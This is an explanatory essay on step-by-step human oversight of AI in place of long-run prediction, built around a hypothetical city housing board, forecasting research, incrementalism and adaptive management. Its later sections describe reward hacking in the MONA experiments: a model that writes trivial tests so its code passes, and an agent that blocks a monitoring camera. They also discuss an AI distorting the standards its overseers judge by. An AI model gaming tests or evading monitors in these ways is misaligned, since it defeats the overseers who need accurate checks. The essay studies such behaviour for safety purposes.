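# Incremental, feedback-based oversight of AI as a substitute for predicting long-run consequences

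## What is step-by-step oversight, and what is it meant to replace?

In step-by-step oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, people judge and correct the AI's actions one small step at a time, without first endorsing a complete long-range plan. The overseer is the person or body that judges the actions and can stop, correct or retrain the AI. The actions at issue are value-laden, meaning their merit depends on what people should care about as well as on facts or technique. Step-by-step oversight is meant to replace the older and more familiar approach of predicting where each available policy leads and choosing the one with the best outcome. That approach requires long-run foresight, the ability to predict effects years or decades ahead well enough to choose by them. Step-by-step oversight is an attempt to rely on much less of it.

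In a hypothetical case, a city owns several thousand flats and has far more applicants than homes. Each month an AI proposes changes to the rules for allotting them, which set how many points an applicant earns for years on the waiting list, overcrowding or disability, and which run-down blocks the city empties for demolition instead of letting again. A housing board oversees the AI. The board cannot determine from any amount of data whether a ten-year wait should outrank a damp room shared by five people, because that is a question of fairness. The effects on neighbourhoods, including who lives beside whom and which schools fill up or shrink, take years to appear. The board also cannot undo a demolition, though it can repeal most rules.

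### Approving a policy by its consequences

Suppose the board wanted to judge a set of rules, *a*, purely by results. In the textbook version it would list the possible outcomes *o*, estimate how likely each is under those rules, decide how good each would be, and add up:

Value of *a* = sum over all *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × V(*o*)

The V term is hard to determine because it contains the whole dispute about fairness. The P term is also hard because someone has to forecast it, and forecasts of social events become less accurate the further ahead the events are.

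Most of what is known about how much worse forecasts get over longer periods comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected probability forecasts from political and economic experts in the late twentieth century and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts in their own fields struggled to outperform educated outsiders, or simple extrapolations from how often events such as changes of leader had happened in the past. Accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, and Tetlock later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out".

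That phrase suggests a steeper drop than Muehlhauser (2019) found when he went back to the scores for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The book also reported only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, so it could not show how accurate forecasts are over decades. Tetlock's next project, a forecasting tournament, mostly asked about events one to six months away. Muehlhauser does draw one hint from its longer forecasts. About a year ahead, ordinary participants leaned toward the correct outcome roughly as often as chance would predict, while the best forecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate at a year as at four months.

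The period covered by the 25-year forecasts has since ended. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about which states would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. The measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows the score for a simple rule that assigns every case the event's true overall frequency, which nobody could have known at the time.

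| Topic | Years ahead | Average forecaster | Frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors rise on both topics as forecasters predict further ahead, but part of the rise has nothing to do with skill. Few borders change in five years, so "no change" is usually right, but it is right less often over longer periods. Comparing the forecasters with the frequency rule is a better test of skill. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, they still clearly beat the rule at 25 years. Specialists did better than the other forecasters on nuclear weapons, but not on borders.

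So people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but the evidence for this is limited. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, the samples are tiny, and participants answered at about one country per minute.

The housing board has a further difficulty, because it needs to know what difference the new rule will make. Neighbourhoods change slowly, so a forecaster who said that a district would look much the same in ten years would often be right, but that forecast would not help the board judge the rule. A project description on the funding site Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, distinguishes "state" forecasts, of what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, of the difference between acting and not acting. Most forecasting research concerns states. The project's author asked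 people to predict the long-run results of randomised trials, and later reported on Manifund that practised forecasters did better than both academics and lay people. That comparison doesn't establish whether their forecasts are good enough to govern by. *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2023) found that forecasters expected too much of a programme that turned out to have no effect, and that those who called themselves experts were especially resistant to news that it was not working.

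### From prediction to correction

An alternative to forecasting better is to make less depend on the forecast. The best-known argument for this comes from the study of technology. In 1980, David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the car's design and use, but could not have foreseen the air pollution.

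Collingridge thought attempts to predict better were doomed and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and with little effort, do little damage and take little to put right. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace much of this to Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who argued for making policy through small changes from the present state. Step-by-step oversight applies the same advice to an AI.

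In the housing case, one turn of the loop begins in March, when the AI proposes a small change, such as raising the points for each year of waiting from two to three. The board can approve, amend or refuse the proposal. If the board approves it, the city lets flats under the new weighting from April. Over the following months, the board's staff track who gets homes, how long disabled applicants wait and how many people turn an offer down. The board then keeps the change, adjusts it or restores the old weighting, and the AI's next proposal starts from the resulting rules.

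The board compares the current rules with the rules as they would be after one change. It never approves a picture of the city in 2045. Members may also learn about their own values in the process. Those who thought they cared most about waiting time may change their minds when they see which families the new weighting moves down the list.

The loop fits the usual account of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that consists of monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. In real-time oversight, someone stops or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects one AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people watch results in aggregate and then retrain or redesign the system, which might start with a designer noticing that performance has drifted over many reports. The housing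 board needs both. It can refuse the March proposal, and if a year of proposals keeps shortchanging disabled applicants, it can have the AI retrained or change its instructions.

### Judging before and judging after

The board makes a foresight judgement when it rates the March proposal by the effects it expects, and a hindsight judgement when it rates the same change in September, having seen who was housed. A hindsight judgement can also rest on simulated effects. In that case, the AI or someone else runs the new weighting on a model of the waiting list, and the board judges the results. The model has to accurately represent the city, so some of the forecasting is still needed, but it now happens in the simulation.

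The distinction matters for training as well as for approval. If the AI learns from the board's ratings, ratings given in March reward proposals that look good to the board, while waiting until September rewards those the board judges to have turned out well.

Hindsight is usually partial. In September the board has seen six months of lettings but none of the change's effects on schools. If it keeps the new weighting, it is implicitly predicting the weighting's effects over the next ten years. Hindsight can also mislead, because a sensible change may look like a failure if a factory happens to close at the same time.

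### Five conditions

Correction can stand in for prediction only if mistakes do come to light and somebody can put them right. That takes five things.

1. *The overseer notices the error.* Something the board looks at has to change when a rule goes wrong. If the weighting discourages some people from applying at all, a board that studies only applicants will see nothing amiss. By the account of Gaube and colleagues, detection depends on how visible an error is and on how able the overseer is to recognise it. Whether human reviewers pay enough attention to manage this is a matter of evidence.

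2. *The overseer notices in time.* A rule may slowly gather the poorest tenants in one district. If the board learns of it in year nine, the school has closed and the families who could leave have left.

3. *The overseer can trace the error to the step that caused it.* After two years the board may have approved twenty changes, while rents, wages and migration moved as well. If evictions rise, it needs to know which change to blame, or whether to blame any of them. Otherwise it may repeal a good rule and keep the bad one.

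4. *The overseer can correct the error at bearable cost.* Restoring a points table takes one vote. Moving a household out of a flat it got under a mistaken rule is lawful perhaps, but cruel. Rebuilding a demolished block and bringing its tenants back together is close to impossible.

5. *The overseer judges by a standard that the AI has not distorted.* Suppose the AI also writes the monthly report and suggests which figures go into it. The board could then be checking the AI's work against a yardstick the AI has bent, with no one intending it. The same goes for the board members' own opinions if they have formed them mostly by reading the AI's arguments.

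The first three conditions are about knowledge, and the fourth is about power to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's dilemma, makes the same division and warns that the circumstances favouring knowledge often conflict with those favouring control. As the board waits, it learns more but becomes less able to change course. The fifth condition hardly arises with a car or a power station because they do not write reports on their own performance.

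### Why the loop needs less foresight

Suppose a step turns out to be a mistake that does harm *h* each month. The overseer takes *d* months to notice it and trace it, and another *r* months to reverse it. Reversal costs *c*, counting any damage that it cannot repair. The total loss is then about

*h* × (*d* + *r*) + *c*

In a made-up example, a bad weighting wrongly passes over 30 households a month, and the board takes four months to spot it and two more to repeal it. By then it has passed over 180 households, which the board can move to the top of the list. If the same weighting were part of a ten-year plan that nobody reopened, the figure would be 3,600. The board can avoid most of the damage without foreseeing the mistake, but it needs some confidence that *h*, *d*, *r* and *c* are all modest, and that its good steps will gain more than its bad ones lose.

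The formula also shows why all five conditions matter. If the board never notices the error or cannot trace it, *d* has no limit. If the error cannot be undone, *c* outweighs every other term. If the standard is distorted, the board counts the harm as a benefit and asks for more of it.

Step-by-step oversight still requires judging how flexible a system will be, which is a different task from predicting its long-run consequences. Collingridge held that a decision-maker can judge flexibility by looking at the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world around it. This is right up to a point. The board can tell without a model of the city that it can repeal a points table but cannot undo a demolition.

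Croy objects that this concedes too much. Monitoring and easy reversal cost money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on them without some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. No one in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because no one knew that fumes needed monitoring. Croy concludes that correctability is worth having but depends on some predictive accuracy, and proposes the milder rule that some of the options under development should always be correctable.

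The objection seems sound, and it limits what the loop can achieve. The board still has to guess what might go wrong in order to know what to count, and to sort the proposals it can reverse from those it cannot. These forecasts are easier than predicting what the city will look like in twenty years, and most extend only months ahead. But a demolition cannot be undone, so the board has to judge it by its predicted long-run consequences, with nothing better to rely on than the kind of forecasts that Tetlock scored.

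## What did incrementalism and adaptive management show about acting without foresight?

Governments have always had to act without knowing the long-run effects of their decisions, so the idea of relying on correction instead of prediction is much older than AI. Most of the experience with it comes from two traditions, incrementalism and adaptive management. Incrementalism means making policy through small changes from the present state, comparing those changes with one another and correcting them by experience. Adaptive management, which grew out of ecology in the 1970s, adds explicit predictions, monitoring and planned revision, so that managers also learn from each action.

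### Lindblom's argument

Charles Lindblom, on whose work Collingridge drew, described the textbook way of choosing a policy in *The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959). In his example, an administrator in charge of inflation policy would list every value at stake, from full employment to the safety of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of the others. The administrator would then list every possible policy, including abolishing all markets and removing all controls, and calculate which one delivers the most value. Lindblom called this the root method and thought nobody could carry it out for a complex problem.

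One obstacle is the number of consequences. Paying farmers to take land out of production changes farm incomes, which may change how many people move to cities. Migration may loosen family ties, which may raise the need for social security, which affects taxes. Lindblom doubted that any official could follow even this chain to its end, let alone trace the effects on foreign crop prices and relations with the Soviet Union. *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961) made the same point about the US federal budget, which was then about $70 billion and filled 2,000 pages. Committees can divide the work, but they still leave thousands of important comparisons unmade.

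The other obstacle is that officials have no ranked list of values to apply. Voters do not supply one, because they choose between candidates who differ on many issues at once, and most budget questions never come up in a campaign. People also disagree on what counts as a goal. One legislator wants lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them as a means to full employment.

Lindblom's alternative was the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons". The official takes the current policy, compares it with a few options that differ from it slightly, and studies only the differences. In terms of the formula for judging a policy by its results, the official compares a proposal *a* with the status quo *s*:

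Value of *a* − value of *s* = sum over all *o* of [P(*o* given *a*) − P(*o* given *s*)] × V(*o*)

An official comparing two policies can ignore every outcome that is equally likely under both. Lindblom pointed out that an official can choose between two versions of juvenile court procedure by looking at what happened after similar changes in the past. The official does not need a theory of how education, housing, policing and jobs together affect juvenile delinquency, and no such theory exists.

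Dropping outcomes from the comparison saves work, but is sound only if those outcomes are equally likely under each option. If the housing board leaves out schools because three points a year is so close to two, it assumes that the change won't affect schools. Lindblom acknowledged that the branch method deliberately leaves out important consequences. His defence was that a planner who tries to include everything will still miss some by accident.

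### Finding out what one values by choosing

Lindblom's account of how people form their values bears most directly on value-laden decisions. Shoppers don't have the complete ranking of all possible baskets of goods that economists attribute to them. They compare one car with another, and some of what they care about, such as how the car looks, becomes relevant only when they face the choice. Lindblom argued that officials choose the same way. Few people can say in the abstract how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment, but they can choose between two budgets that offer slightly different amounts of each. They also expect to learn from living with the result, so their choice of policies shapes their aims about as much as the reverse.

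So people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In Lindblom's example, liberals in the US Congress wanted a stronger welfare state, conservatives wanted to weaken union demands for private pensions, and both voted to extend old-age insurance. On the housing board, two members can vote for three points a year, one because patience deserves a reward and the other because applicants find the rule easy to understand. Lindblom thought agreement on the policy itself was the only practicable test of whether it was good.

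Agreement is a weaker test than it sounds. It shows that the people making the decision accept the step, but not that they understand it, and it doesn't take anyone else's views into account.

### Small steps and many watchdogs

Lindblom expected policies to go wrong often, but he thought officials could keep mistakes from lasting by making policy in a series of small steps. He gave four reasons. The official knows from earlier steps what similar ones tend to do. No step has to be a final solution, so none requires a prediction beyond anyone's knowledge. The official can test the prediction behind each step by taking the next one. And the official can usually correct an error sooner than if policy moved in large steps years apart.

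Lindblom argued that other people would deal with the consequences a policymaker overlooked. In his example, a president proposes a large road-building programme for defence and economic growth, and ignores the owners of toll roads, the people whose homes stand in the way, and the churches. The toll-road authorities object as soon as the plan reaches Congress, and others object later to the officials building the roads. Years afterwards, the churches notice that people go driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back, perhaps without knowing that the road programme was the cause. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment, in which many bodies with narrow interests respond to what the others do and together take account of more consequences than a central planner could.

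The example also shows the method's main weakness. The churches act years later, which is fine if they can still win back a congregation but would be too late for a demolished neighbourhood. Lindblom conceded that one agency might destroy something of value before another could step in, and that some interests have only weak watchdogs. Lindblom also wrote that the method has no built-in safeguard for all relevant values and can miss excellent policies merely because no chain of past steps leads to them. Policies made this way "will continue to be as foolish as they are wise". Lindblom still claimed that the method beats a futile attempt at completeness, based mostly on common knowledge about Washington.

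The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar position earlier by thinking about scientific method. Popper's 1940 lecture *Ideal and reality in society* contrasts the "Utopian" engineer, who first draws a blueprint of the whole society, with the "piecemeal" engineer, who alters one institution at a time and tackles the worst existing evils. Popper preferred the piecemeal approach because people agree more readily about present suffering than about an ideal, a mistake in one institution does limited damage, and ideals change during the decades a blueprint takes to carry out. Reforming everything at once also makes it impossible to tell which change had which effect. Popper also considered power, which Lindblom's article largely takes for granted. He argued that a ruler bent on rebuilding society has to ignore complaints, and so loses the information needed to correct mistakes. But it can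 be hard to tell at the time whether a reform is piecemeal or Utopian. Popper himself at first took the early Soviet experiments for piecemeal reform, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

### What the critics said

Yehezkel Dror, a policy scientist, replied to Lindblom in 1964 with *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* Dror thought small changes were enough only where present policies already worked tolerably well and where the problems and the available means of dealing with them stayed much the same. Dror feared that elsewhere officials would use the theory as a respectable excuse for doing very little.

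Lindblom gave his longest reply in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), where he argued that small steps need not be slow. A rapid series of them can change a society faster than a major reform once in a generation. He blamed the slow pace of American policy on the number of people able to block it. This answers the charge that incrementalism is slow, at least in principle, but does less to address its tendency to leave things as they are. *Lindblom's lament* points out that he wrote a great deal against redesigning policy from scratch and very little about doing nothing, although later work on political institutions and in psychology suggests that the status quo has a strong hold on people.

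Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, objected in 1967 that small steps may lead back to where they started or off in many directions at once. They also take place within limits set by a few large decisions, such as going to war or starting a space programme, and a theory of small steps is no help in making those. Etzioni proposed "mixed scanning", which he illustrated with a weather satellite that has two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other zooms in on whatever looks odd. Policy-makers would likewise review the broad options in outline from time to time and work in small steps in between.

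By 1979 Lindblom was willing to add wide-ranging and even utopian thinking about possible futures to the incremental routine, so the two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Mixed scanning is difficult because it requires knowing which decisions deserve a broad review. A war obviously does, but it is harder to see that a change in a points table will slowly sort a city by income, and noticing this in advance takes some of the foresight that people hoped to do without.

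In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (1980), the political scientist Ian Lustick described conditions in which incrementalism works badly. One is when harm appears only past a threshold. If a lake absorbs each extra tonne of waste without visible harm until it suddenly cannot, the results of earlier steps don't show that the next one will be harmful. Effects that lie dormant for years cause a similar problem, because policy-makers take many more steps before they see the results of the first. Incrementalism also does poorly when a problem can't be divided into parts that people can adjust separately, because fixing one part then damages another.

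An incrementalist can fairly answer that a central planner would often have missed the threshold too. But even a rough warning that a threshold may exist is useful without its exact position, and getting that warning requires studying the lake, because comparing each step with the last one will not produce it.

Lindblom's article became one of the most cited in its field, yet Bendor (2015) judged it a "spent intellectual force" in *Incrementalism*, an essay for the 75th anniversary of the journal that had published Lindblom's article. Bendor separated Lindblom's critique of full analysis from the strategy he recommended, which most readers had conflated. The critique has held up well, since later research has strengthened the evidence that individuals have limited mental capacity and that conflicting preferences shape policy. The strategy has nearly vanished as a package, but its main ingredients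 (searching close to the current solution, adapting step by step, and pooling the intelligence of many minds) are thriving separately in applied fields such as computer science and operations research. Those fields often combine them with optimisation, which Lindblom argued against.

Searching by small steps works well in computing partly because the programmer usually has a score to improve and can test thousands of steps quickly. Lindblom's officials had neither advantage. The method's success in computing is therefore weak evidence that it will work for oversight by a housing board, whose members dispute the score and wait months for each result.

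### Turning policy into a test

Adaptive management tries to make the learning in Lindblom's scheme less accidental. The ecologist C. S. Holling edited the founding book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, developed much of the mathematics. The procedure has five parts:

1. The managers write down rival models of how the system works, including ones they doubt, and give each a weight for how likely it is to be right.
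2. Each model yields a prediction of what a proposed action will do.
3. The managers choose an action and carry it out.
4. They measure what happens.
5. They raise the weights of the models that predicted well, lower the others, and choose again.

The fifth part usually follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

New weight of model *i* = (old weight of *i* × probability of the data if *i* is right) ÷ (the same product summed over all models)

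Suppose the housing board raises the points for a year's waiting from two to three. Under one model, this lengthens the average wait of disabled applicants by one month, and under a rival model, by four. The board thinks the two models are equally likely. The measured increase is three months, but the random error in such figures is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about two months. Bayes' rule therefore raises the probability of the second model from 50% to only 59%, so the board learns very little even though it ran its feedback loop correctly.

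Now suppose it had gone from two points to four, and that both predicted effects and the measured rise had also doubled. The second model would move to 82%. So safety and learning conflict. A small step does little harm if it is wrong, but its effect is hard to distinguish from other changes. In general, halving the size of an effect means the board needs about four times as much data to detect it.

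*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) distinguishes passive from active adaptive management. In the passive form, managers act on their current best model and update it as results arrive. They learn only what the policy they would have chosen anyway happens to reveal, so if rival models predict the same result under that policy, monitoring can't show which is right. In the active form, managers choose some actions partly for what they will learn, and accept a worse result now for a better-informed choice later. The housing board could use the new weighting in half the city's districts, chosen by lot, and keep the old one in the rest. This would make the comparison much sharper without making the step bigger, and because the factory closure hits the whole city at once, its effects would not be mistaken for those of the new weighting. The experiment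 would also mean treating similar applicants differently for a year, which some members will think unfair.

### Ducks

The best-known success is the management of duck hunting in North America. Every year the US Fish and Wildlife Service sets the length of the season and the number of birds a hunter may take. For decades, biologists disagreed about whether ducks shot by hunters are additional deaths or would mostly have died anyway, and whether breeding falls off sharply or only slightly as the population grows. In 1995 the Service stopped trying to settle these questions first and combined the possible answers into four models of the mid-continent mallard population, each weighted at 25%.

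Each spring, crews in aircraft and on the ground count ducks and ponds across the breeding grounds, and the Service compares the count with what each model predicted. It updates the weight given to each model, then calculates which of a few preset packages of rules should give the largest harvest over the long run, with a penalty if the population is likely to fall below a target. The Service no longer has to wait for disagreements about biology to be settled before it acts. *Multilevel Learning in the Adaptive Management of Waterfowl Harvests*, a 2015 review by Fred Johnson and colleagues after twenty years of the scheme, credits it with calming a long-running dispute over the rules and adding to knowledge.

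The conditions were unusually favorable. The Service decides once a year and gets a result within the year. It had survey data going back to the 1950s and the legal power to change the rules. Most importantly, the goal was settled, so it only had to learn how ducks respond. Learning was still slow because the scheme is passive. It chose the most generous package season after season from 1997 on, so the models' predictions had little chance to differ.

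### Plans that never became experiments

*Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments in actual management, and only two of those were well designed, with proper controls and repetition. Most of the others had disappeared without a visible result or were stuck in endless refinement of their computer models.

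Some of the causes Walters gave were technical. The models could not link fast changes in water flow to slow changes in wildlife, and the data they needed did not exist. But much of the trouble was institutional. Managers thought that experiments and monitoring cost too much or put rare species at risk, and some researchers and agencies saw the approach as a threat to their existing programmes. Some experiments also exposed value conflicts that the planning had hidden, such as when restoring a river would harm an endangered species that had done well under the old regime.

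The twenty-five cases come from one person's career, so they are not a random sample, but that person had every reason to want the method to succeed. Walters reported much the same ten years later from a larger set of fisheries cases. The main lesson is that a plan for a feedback loop is weak evidence that the loop will operate in practice. For it to operate, somebody has to pay for the monitoring and publicly admit to not knowing the answer.

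### Cod

The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador had an annual cycle of feedback, though it was not designed as an experiment. Scientists estimated the stock, the Canadian government set a quota, the fleet fished, and the scientists estimated the stock again. After Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, the government aimed to set quotas that would let the stock rebuild.

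For much of the 1980s, estimates of the cod stock were too high. One reason was that scientists relied partly on how much cod the trawlers caught per hour. Cod gather in dense shoals, and skippers with good equipment find them, so catches per hour can hold steady even as the total number of fish collapses. Inshore fishermen, who wait for the fish to come to them, were already complaining of poor catches. In 1989 the scientists revised their figures sharply downward. Their advice implied cutting the quota by 53%, from 266,000 tonnes to about 125,000, to meet the government's own target. The minister cut it by about 12%, to 235,000.

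In July 1992 the government closed the northern cod fishery, and around 30,000 people lost their work. It expected the closure to last two years but did not lift the moratorium until 2024. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) attributes much of the collapse to overestimates of the stock and to the use of commercial catch rates as a measure of abundance. Researchers still disagree about how much the unusually cold water contributed.

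Three of the five conditions for correction failed here. The overseers noticed late, the measure they used came partly from the fleet they were regulating, and the damage was very slow to undo. The minister's 1989 decision also shows a problem that Lindblom's theory passes over. Moderate adjustment is sensible while things are roughly in order, but here it was a small correction to a large mistake, and the fleet kept fishing far above the target for three more years.

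### What carries over to an AI overseer

Several of these practices can be used to oversee AI without change. An overseer can compare an AI's proposal with the present rules instead of an ideal, and can discover what it cares about by doing so. It can write down what it expects before approving a step, which takes very little effort and makes a bad result harder to explain away. It can try a change in some districts and not in others. The cod case is a strong reason to have a source of measurements that the AI neither produces nor selects, and Lindblom's account of watchdogs is a reason to show the proposals to tenants' groups, schools and disability charities as well as to the board.

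The timing carries over less well to AI. The critics in Congress and the churches in Lindblom's account had years to notice a problem because the road-builders also took years. The duck managers make one decision for every count. The housing board, with monthly proposals and effects that take six months to show, already has about six untested changes in force at any time. If the AI adjusted the rules every day, there would be about 180, and the board could no longer tell which change had caused which effect. The branch method allows an overseer to slow the AI to the pace of the evidence, but doing so gives up much of the benefit of a fast AI.

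Both traditions also assumed that whoever proposed a step knew about as little about its consequences as whoever judged it. That was never quite true, since lobbyists and trawler companies know things that ministers do not, but rivals with similar knowledge could usually expose them, and nobody could see far ahead. Lindblom trusted small steps because they resemble past ones, so officials have some idea what will follow. An AI with a predictive advantage, meaning it can predict the effects of its actions better than its overseers can, may know that two proposals that look equally familiar to the board will have quite different results. Whichever one the AI puts forward, the board will compare them at the margin, as Lindblom advised, and see no difference. Agreement among the members, Lindblom's test of a good policy, would not reveal one either.

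## Can an overseer's approval of each action guide an AI safely?

An overseer who cannot tell which of two proposals is worse still has some protection if the AI had no reason to pick the worse one. Whether it had a reason depends largely on its training. An AI that learns from ratings tends to repeat whatever earned high ratings, so it matters what the overseer rates and which later results count. One long-standing suggestion is to rate only the action itself and leave out any later results.

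### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed guiding an AI by its overseer's approval of each action in *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on the reference site Arbital. In the essay, an AI named Arthur works for an overseer named Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In a later note, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote the rule as maximising V(*a*), which is how good the human operator would consider action *a* on reflection. V is the value Hugh would place on an action, rather than the value of an outcome as in the textbook formula, so any forecasting is part of Hugh's judgement.

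Hugh, the overseer, doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur, the AI, acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say. Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had hours to think, a staff of assistants and powerful computers. Even so, the results are limited by whichever of the two is less able. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think is good, which may not be the winning move.

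In return, Christiano expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work and somebody soon notices, whereas an AI pursuing a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem. There is also no need to decide in advance what the AI should do in unforeseen situations.

The ratings must reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead rate a fatal crossing −1,000 and a needless wait 0.9, the expected rating is about −9 for crossing and 0.9 for waiting, so Arthur waits. A housing board that only votes yes or no gives its AI the first kind of rating, which scores every mistake the same.

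The proposal also offers some protection against manipulation, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), drawing on an earlier argument by Abram Demski. An AI that chooses plans to earn a high future rating from a person could do so by brainwashing them. If it instead chooses plans by what the person thinks of them now, a plan to brainwash them will rate badly because they haven't been brainwashed yet. Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. People cannot inspect plans nearly as fast as an AI considers them, so a learned imitation of the overseer has to do most of the rating, and its ratings will sometimes be wrong. The imitation also has no more knowledge than the overseer, who cannot rate a plan in a field of technology that doesn't exist yet.

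### Replacing future reward with approval

The most developed training method along these lines is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It modifies reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose, in each situation *s*, the action *a* that maximises

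*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + γⁿ*r*ₙ]

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking the action now, and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the rewards for the *n* remaining steps in the task. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. E means the average over the ways events might unfold, given how the AI will act later.

MONA drops everything in the brackets and maximises

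*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

where *A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because training looks no further than the present step. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer does look further. In the terms used for the housing board, *A* is a foresight judgement.

The purpose is to prevent one kind of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A hack can take a single action or several, with an early step that looks harmless and sets up a later one.

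Suppose the housing board rewards its AI partly for how satisfied applicants say they are. In March the AI can propose surveying everyone who has ever applied, or only those still on the waiting list. In April it proposes allocation rules. Some of these rules drive discouraged people off the list, so those who remain are happier on average. Say the March reward is 5 for either survey, and April's reward will be 6 with the full survey and 9 with the narrow one. With no discounting, the totals are 11 and 14, so ordinary training favours the narrow survey. Under MONA, April's reward has no influence on the choice in March. The AI learns to propose the full survey if the board likes it even slightly better. If the board sees no difference, training doesn't push the AI towards either option.

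So the board can avoid this hack without working out what the narrow survey was for. The hack can succeed only if the board prefers the narrow survey, perhaps because it costs less.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram. Arrows run from each action to the state it produces, from each state to the next, and from each state to its reward. An AI has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that is counted in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they all end at the present step, so the AI gains nothing by shaping later states or rewards. It can still gain by influencing the rating it is about to receive, such as by making a poor action look promising.

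If *A* equals the true long-run value of each action, assuming the best possible choices follow it, MONA finds the best policy. If *A* instead equals the value of each action when a particular expert takes over afterwards, the AI performs at least as well as that expert. An overseer can therefore train an AI that outperforms them, but the AI still relies on *A* for guidance about long-run consequences.

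### Writing tests that are too easy

In the first of two relevant experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first read a description, such as a request for a program that checks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides, and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected answer. A fixed model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the possible cases. The AI then wrote the program and earned a reward based mainly on the share of its own tests the program passed.

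A two-step hack is possible here. If every triangle in the tests has two equal sides, a program that always answers "true" will pass them all.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacks of this kind. The AI wrote correct but trivial tests, and its observed score was high, but its true score, on thorough tests it had not written, was low. The MONA-trained AI had a lower observed score and a higher true score. Each method had ten training runs, and both versions of the AI tried the hack during training. Both received the same ratings. The only difference was that under MONA the reward for the finished program did not reinforce the choice of tests.

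A manager who saw only the observed scores would have chosen the worse programmer. But the researchers designed the task to contain a hack, and they told the model to program badly because it was already too good at such problems to improve. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works in a language model, but it doesn't show how often such hacks arise in ordinary work.

The test-writing experiment also shows that rating individual steps is not enough. The ordinary version received a reward for each step too, but it still hacked because the later reward influenced the earlier choice. Developers have other reasons to reward individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as tasks get longer.

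### Blocking the camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place in a four-by-four grid and lasts up to 50 moves. The AI earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the AI can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

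Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that behaves as intended, which gave them an overseer with perfect foresight. They varied the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps over which training rewards the AI for an action's results. The AI pushed in a single box when the horizon was one step, which is MONA, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was long.

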